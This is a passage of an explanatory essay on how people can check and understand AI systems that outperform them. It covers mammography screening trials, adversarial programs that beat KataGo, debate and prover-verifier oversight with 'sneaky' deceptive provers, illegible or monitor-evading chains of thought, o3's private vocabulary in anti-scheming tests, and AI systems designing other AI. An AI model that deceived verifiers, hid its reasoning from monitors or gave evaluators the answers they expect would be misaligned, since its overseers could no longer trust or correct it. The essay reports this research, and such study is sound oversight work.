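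The gain in sensitivity was significant (*p* = 0.031), but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 75 extra cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Doctors might have found some of the rest at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper calls the second possibility unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. It will take longer to learn whether finding them earlier saves lives.

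The trial produced these results without anyone needing to know why a mammogram scored 10. Random assignment made the two groups alike on average in everything except how radiologists read the images, so any difference in outcome had to come from the reading or from chance. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial supports using the program with a radiologist and did not test the program reading alone.

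### When the conditions change

MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1 per cent for the older one. It did no better on interval cancers (44.5 against 45.0 per cent). A hospital that installs the newer version, even if it is better, is using a program that MASAI didn't test. Where the score decides how many radiologists look at an image, the update can also change who gets a second reading.

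The images a program receives can also change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1 per cent of cancers, including those that appeared over 39 months of follow-up, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first radiologist. When the researchers later ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found that the data had shifted and had to reset the system's threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. They could detect the shift and correct for it without understanding the network, but only because they were still comparing its output with what they expected.

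Small groups of patients are harder to protect in this way. If a program worked badly for 1 per cent of women, that would be about 530 women in each group of MASAI, and at the standard rate only one of those 530 would have an interval cancer. Even if the program tripled their rate, the trial could hardly have detected the increase. The trial's average would not show which women were at risk, but a doctor who understood the program's reasons might be able to predict this.

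### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, the free Go program that researchers use to grade professionals' moves, has one of the best records of any program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. These opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, yet they played Go so badly that amateurs could beat them. They won by drawing KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts could learn to do the same against several leading programs without a computer's help.

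More calculation did not remove the weakness. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of the games when it searched ten million positions at every move. The weakness had not shown up in its games against ordinary opponents, including copies of itself, because they seldom create the positions that expose it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first gave the program extra training on examples of the losing positions, the second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the third used a different type of neural network. The first two protected the program well against opponents it had already met, but newly trained opponents overcame all three. After the nine rounds, a new opponent trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defended program won 81 per cent of its games at a moderate depth of search.

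The various ways of beating the program look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against. The program apparently learned each one separately and missed what they had in common. So an amateur who followed the game could have noticed a danger that the superhuman program did not detect.

These results show that a track record is a guide only to similar cases. If a program handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without an error, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases of that kind. That figure doesn't apply to cases chosen because the program fails on them. Mammograms aren't chosen that way, so hospitals should not expect failure rates like KataGo's. But a new scanner or a rare disease can produce images unlike those in the trial, and the trial's error rate doesn't apply to them.

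### Debate before a weaker judge

If the dangerous errors are the ones nobody thought to test, a second machine might look for them. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a way to do this. Two programs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to defend their own answer or attack the other's. A human judge then decides which program gave the most true and useful information. Only one program can win, so each can gain by exposing the other's errors.

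Chess shows how debate could help a weak judge. Suppose a program reports that White can force mate in ten moves. A full check might cover 20 trillion lines of play. In a debate, that program plays White and its rival plays Black. The judge sees one line of at most 19 moves, counting both sides, and needs to know only the rules. If the report is true, White has an answer to every defence. If it's false, Black has a defence that works, and the line ends without mate.

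Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem. With a single adviser, a judge who can do only a quick check can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers have certificates. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. The standard PSPACE problem has the same form as the mate. It is to decide whether the first player has a choice such that, for every choice by the second, the first has another choice, and so on, that makes a given formula true. The debaters make the choices, and the judge checks the formula once.

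But the judge has seen only one of the 20 trillion lines. That line supports the claim only because Black's player was trying to refute it and was good enough to succeed if the claim were false. Suppose the claim of mate in ten is false, Black needs nine correct replies to show this, and Black's player has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. It will find all nine only 63 per cent of the time, and in the other debates the judge may accept the false claim. Perfect play is a strong assumption for two programs trained against each other. KataGo also trained against itself, and it did not discover the weakness that a specialised opponent later found.

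The judge must also be able to settle the last step. A debate about a brain scan could end at one bright spot that a radiologist recognises as blood. If a diagnosis depends on 200 faint features combined, no single feature will settle it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a related problem, in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument where some step must be wrong but neither debater can find which one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate to deal with this problem. One program divides a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that honesty can win without unlimited computing power, but only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

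### How debate has done in tests

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment on handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels to a judge, a network that saw only those pixels. The judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9 per cent from six pixels revealed in a debate. The debaters could not misstate a pixel's brightness, which made the judge's task much easier than a doctor's.

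In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate the answers to questions about a story. The judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could show them verified quotations. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent without a debate. However, these judges could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer, but where the judge already had all the information, debate gave no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. A chess player trying to understand a superhuman move is closer to the judge who has all the information,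 since the player can see the whole board.

In a 2025 test closer to medicine, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed statements about COVID-19 (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*). Those who followed a debate between two models were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate than those who consulted a single model. Other people had already established whether the statements were true, so the experiment doesn't show how debate would work for a diagnosis that no doctor can confirm.

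In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the difference in strength between an overseer and the model it oversees. They rated language models on an Elo scale, like the one used for chess players, and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points stronger. In chess, the stronger player would expect about 91 per cent of the points at that distance. The overseer's estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in debate and 9 to 14 per cent in three other games, one of which involved finding a fault hidden in computer code. Even the rate for debate is too low for a hospital to rely on.

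### Training a machine to write checkable solutions

Another approach is to train the machine to give answers that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first trained a strong language model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but people with little time to check its solutions made more mistakes.

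The team then trained two models together over several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The strong model learns to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
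3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones that had fooled it.

As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool and people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though no people took part in the training. But the helpful model gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correctness alone, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Users who want solutions they can check may therefore have to accept more wrong ones. The team suggests that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite it for the reader.

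The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch. Someone who trained a model this way would have to be sure it was explaining and not deceiving, since it would have become better at both. The method also needs known correct answers. Biopsies could provide these for some diagnoses, but when a superhuman engine makes a move that no person understands, nobody has a list of correct reasons to check against.

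### Picking the honest adviser at chess

In 2023, members of the forum LessWrong began a series of informal games called Deception Chess, which puts a person in the judge's position. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and can consult three experts who are better than both. One expert wants the player to win, while the other two pretend to help but want the player to lose. The player can question all three and ask them to criticise each other's suggestions, but can't use a chess engine.

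The weak player can't just follow the majority, because the liars may agree. The player can't identify the honest adviser by track record either, because a liar can recommend sound moves for 39 turns and a losing one on the fortieth. To catch the losing move, the player has to understand the honest adviser's objection to it. This may be easy if the move loses a piece at once, but very hard if the harm comes ten moves later.

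The volunteers have played too few games to show how often a weak player can manage this. A player who guessed would name the honest adviser in one game out of three on average, and would have a 26 per cent chance of being right in at least two games out of three and a 4 per cent chance of being right in all three. The advisers were also human, so a player could look for hesitation or a change of tone, which a machine trained to persuade might not show.

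## Whether comprehension falls as capability rises

Trials and debates will matter more if machines become harder to understand as they get stronger. Strogatz expects a short period of insight and then a decline. Chris Olah, who in 2019 led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks, drew a curve that changes direction more often. Evan Hubinger (2019) described the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate.

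| Strength of the model | What people find inside it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | Clear meanings | It has few parts, such as the fixed number by which a linear regression multiplies each factor |
| Middling | Confused concepts | It lacks the capacity for the concepts it needs, so it uses others that only roughly fit |
| Up to about human level | Crisp, human-like concepts | It has room for the full concepts |
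| Beyond human level | Crisp but increasingly alien concepts | It finds useful concepts that people have not formed |

Olah based the rising part mainly on image networks. He found clearer concepts in InceptionV1, from 2014, than in the weaker AlexNet, from 2012. He thought people could, with enough work, translate a whole network into readable code, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. A team could follow such a program piece by piece, even though nobody could carry it out by hand.

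A reader asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve. Olah called his answer wild speculation, but thought the program must have concepts that Go players lack, and hoped people could still learn them with effort. He expected the last stretch of the curve to consist of concepts that are very useful once learned but increasingly hard to learn. Hubinger thought the drop at the end of the curve came only from assuming that the human overseer works unaided. If machines helped interpret the concepts, he wrote, understanding might level off or keep rising.

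In the discussion below Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan found the evidence for the rising part weak. Researchers could name the pattern that a part of a network seemed to detect, but they didn't know how the network had built it. When they searched without constraints for the image that activated that part most, they often got an unrecognizable picture. Filan also argued that even familiar concepts can be hard to find, since neuroscientists still can't read most human concepts from the brain's wiring. About a year after the post, he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside a program. The AlphaZero experiment with four grandmasters has since come closer to this in chess, though it had no control group.

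Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that readable code could match a network that works with continuous numbers. Gabriel Goh, from Olah's team, suggested testing this by replacing the network with the readable version and seeing whether accuracy drops. Nobody has yet done this for a network as strong as AlphaZero.

### Why machines might share people's concepts

The opposing view is that strong networks will end up with concepts like ours because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the AI researcher John Wentworth (2021) started from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. An engineer who wants to know how hard steam will push a piston needs the pressure, not the position of every molecule. Wentworth hypothesises that most human concepts are short summaries of this kind, and that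 very different minds would learn roughly the same ones. In his slides, he adds that something like this must often be true for science to work.

Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would find the natural summaries in any environment, so that researchers could compare them with the concepts that people and networks use. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected that languages, cultures and academic fields already divide the world differently, even though people have much the same kind of brain. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) gave proofs for several of his results but criticised the project's progress and methods.

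In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues similarly proposed that neural networks trained on different data, even pictures and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. They tried to measure this convergence and gave three reasons for it. There are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one well, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if there is one, and training favours simple solutions.

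They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to judge whether two events tend to occur close together. The best measure of similarity for this task is, up to a constant,

*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a* and *b* together) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

If two events each make up 10 per cent of observations and the pair makes up 2 per cent of all pairs, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, so the events occur together twice as often as chance would predict. A camera and a written diary that both recorded every event without loss would contain the same frequencies, so a network trained on the pictures and another trained on the diary would learn the same *K*.

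Real pictures and sentences leave out different information. A photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech, and a caption omits most of what a photograph shows. Still, Huh and colleagues found that colour fits the theory well. Networks that learned only which colour words occur together in text arranged the colours much as human vision does, and so did a model based on which colours occur together in images.

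The argument also covers only systems trained to do many tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a specialised system may do better with shortcuts or with representations detached from reality. Most of the chess engines and image classifiers that people find hard to understand are specialised, so the hypothesis is a better reason to expect progress in understanding language models than in understanding those systems.

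### How closely networks agree

To compare a vision network with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement or large differences.

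Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more items. For one pair of networks, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The small set may contain only a few other vehicles, so both networks match a picture of a car to those. In the large set, the vision network can match the picture to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

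Comparing the ten nearest neighbours is a much finer test in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024, because ten is about 1 per cent of the smaller set but only one in 1.5 million of the larger. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent at every size, agreement held steady. Pairs of networks that both used text, or both used images, still shared 35 to 62 per cent of their ten neighbours in the large sets, so substantial agreement is possible even on the finer test. Vision and language networks seem to agree on broad categories but differ in how they arrange the details. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

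The team also tested 55 language models, including newer ones. Their agreement with vision networks no longer rose with their scores on knowledge and reasoning tests, although the old trend partly held for scores on text prediction and common sense.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned whether the trend was real. They showed that some measures of agreement between networks rise with the networks' size even when their inputs are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 and 40 layers offer 960 pairs, so the best match can score well by chance. The team corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times and measuring how high mismatched captions could score. The trend in overall layout largely disappeared, but the agreement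 about near neighbours remained.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that this correction can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and agreement into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence in overall layout is still an open question.

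*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reported large-scale agreement on a different measure, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88 per cent of the links two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the earlier one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warned that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations, and recommended studying what networks do with their representations.

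Even if all networks used the same concepts, people wouldn't necessarily understand the networks. For example, if every network that predicts race from X-rays used the same concept, radiologists would still lack it.

### Comparing weaker networks with stronger ones

The two views make different predictions about what researchers will find as networks improve.

| Comparison | Olah's curve | Shared concepts |
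|---|---|---|
| Weak networks with others near human level | People find the stronger ones easier to read | The same |
| Networks near human level with others far above it | Concepts move away from people's | Concepts stay close to people's |
| Two very strong networks trained separately | May agree or differ | Agree closely |

One finding about AlphaZero supports both views. It learned some human chess concepts by itself, so those concepts are useful to a very different player. The layer-by-layer chess study covered only one network, so it can't distinguish between the two views.

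Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested people's understanding of image networks directly in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw pictures that strongly activated one unit of a network and others that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, another name for Olah's InceptionV1, and did worse on some. In a 2024 follow-up, Zimmermann and others replaced the participants with an automatic score that matched human results well. Across 835 networks, the more accurate networks tended to have units that were harder to interpret.

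This decline contradicts a simple rule that better networks are clearer, but it may fit Olah's curve. In the standard test of image recognition, GoogLeNet's five guesses missed the right label for 6.7 per cent of pictures, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained person. Networks overtook people on that test the following year, so the decline may be the last part of the curve. It may also result from looking at single units. A larger network can spread one concept over many units, which would make the concept hard to see in any one of them, though it might still be clear as a direction in the activations.

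*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the representation Huh and colleagues describe, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain activity better. For vision, Drew Linsley and colleagues found a reversal in *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex* (2023). Early image networks predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex better as they became more accurate, but later networks, which were still more accurate, predicted it worse. Olah's curve predicts this reversal, though the evidence concerns monkeys' neurons and only one kind of task.

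The most informative experiment, which no published study has run, would measure what people can learn from machines of different strengths. Researchers could take saved versions of AlphaZero from various stages of training, extract concepts from each, and give similar players the same number of hours to learn them. If Olah is right, players would gain less per hour from the versions far above human level.

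### New words for machine concepts

If strong networks do have alien concepts, people will need a way to talk about them. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that existing words are not enough, because using them shifts people's understanding of a machine's concept towards the nearest human one. They propose inventing words that are precise enough to be informative and general enough to reuse.

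Go players have already done something like this. English had no word for the possibilities left in stones that look lost, so Western players borrowed the Japanese word *aji*, which literally means "taste". They learned the concept by seeing many examples and using it in their own games.

Hewitt and colleagues showed how to teach a language model a new word:

1. Add the word to the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers to represent it.
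2. Keep all the model's other weights fixed, and adjust only this list, using examples of answers that have the desired quality.
3. Put the word in a request and see whether the answers change as intended.

One word in the experiment controlled the length of answers, and another made the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone can learn a machine's concept.

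Later in 2025, Hewitt and others asked models to explain the new words (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*). They tested each explanation by putting it in the request in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations passed this test but made no sense to people, so a word can let people control a model without helping them understand it. For example, one model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced short answers, and asking for a "lack answer" did make the answers shorter.

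The proposal needs a test like Michie's. Schut and colleagues' unnamed chess concepts would be good candidates, since the grandmasters didn't know which puzzles belonged together. One group of players could study positions grouped under a new word, while another studied the same positions and moves without the grouping. If the word helps, the first group should find better moves in new positions, and its members should agree on where the word applies. Researchers would also need to show that changing the activations behind the concept changes the machine's play.

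Such a test would probably fail for a pattern of many faint features, which a doctor could name and still be unable to see.

### Whether written reasoning stays readable

A language model's written reasoning can become illegible even if all its concepts are human. Companies train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and strengthening whatever led to a correct answer. If only the answer counts, clear and garbled reasoning get the same reward when they reach the same answer. If clear reasoning succeeded 80 per cent of the time and a private shorthand succeeded 81 per cent of the time, training would favour the shorthand. Models start out readable because they learned from human writing, but rewarding only correct answers doesn't keep them readable.

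In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained with rewards for correct answers and a basic format. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models. Many of them wrote passages of reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear answer. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. The reasoning became less legible on harder questions, where readers most need to be able to follow it.

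It is less clear whether the garbled passages help a model answer correctly. When Jose made a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, though cutting out text may have disrupted the model in ways unrelated to the text's meaning. But when a model tried the same question several times, its less legible attempts were no more likely to succeed.

Models can also use ordinary words in private senses. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" in odd ways while it reasoned. These are also new terms for machine concepts, but nobody has taught people what they mean.

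Even when a model's reasoning is imperfect, a reader may still be able to use it to catch misbehaviour, a property researchers call monitorability. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and that further training on outcomes had not made them much harder to monitor. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power.

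In September 2026, however, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This could happen even if the written reasoning was clear, because a stronger model may solve more of a problem without writing anything down.

The differences between companies' models suggest that legibility depends partly on training. Developers can reward readable reasoning, as DeepSeek did, but a model may then learn to write orderly reasons regardless of how it reached its answer.

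### AI systems designed by other AI systems

Researchers who can't read AlphaZero's weights can still explain how it searches and how they trained it. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued in 2026 that people may lose this kind of understanding too. According to Tech Edition's *Microsoft warns that understanding of AI may be slipping*, they point out that AI systems now help design and refine other AI systems, in repeated cycles that can outpace human understanding. People could still measure how well each new system performs but would find it increasingly hard to explain why. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity.

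They describe a second problem, interactional opacity, in which AI systems that work together develop ways of communicating that work for them but people can't follow. To limit both problems, they want AI systems to produce explanations as they build other systems, and they want researchers to encourage communication that people can read. They also warn that models may learn to give the answers evaluators expect, and recommend adding tests closer to real use.

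A 1996 experiment showed that a design can work without making sense to anyone. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart on a reconfigurable chip. Some of the circuit's cells had no wired connection that could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. It apparently relied on physical effects that a human engineer would have avoided.

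But Thompson's program changed the circuit at random and kept whatever worked. An AI system that designs by writing code, running experiments and recording the results leaves much more for people to read, but they may not have time to read it all. If a system makes 1,000 changes a day and a person needs half an hour to understand each one, reviewing one day's changes takes 500 hours. A company could hire more reviewers. It could also have other AI systems summarise the changes, but the reviewers would then depend on the summaries.

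If Horvitz and West are right, engineers should become less able to predict which design changes will help, even when they have the full records and plenty of time. Companies could measure this by asking their engineers for such predictions every few months, but there are no such published results.

Horvitz and West also suggest that people may "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". So far, Go players have instead studied superhuman programs more closely than they ever studied weak ones. But a player has to choose each move alone, while a doctor can use a program during every appointment and so has much less reason to learn from it.
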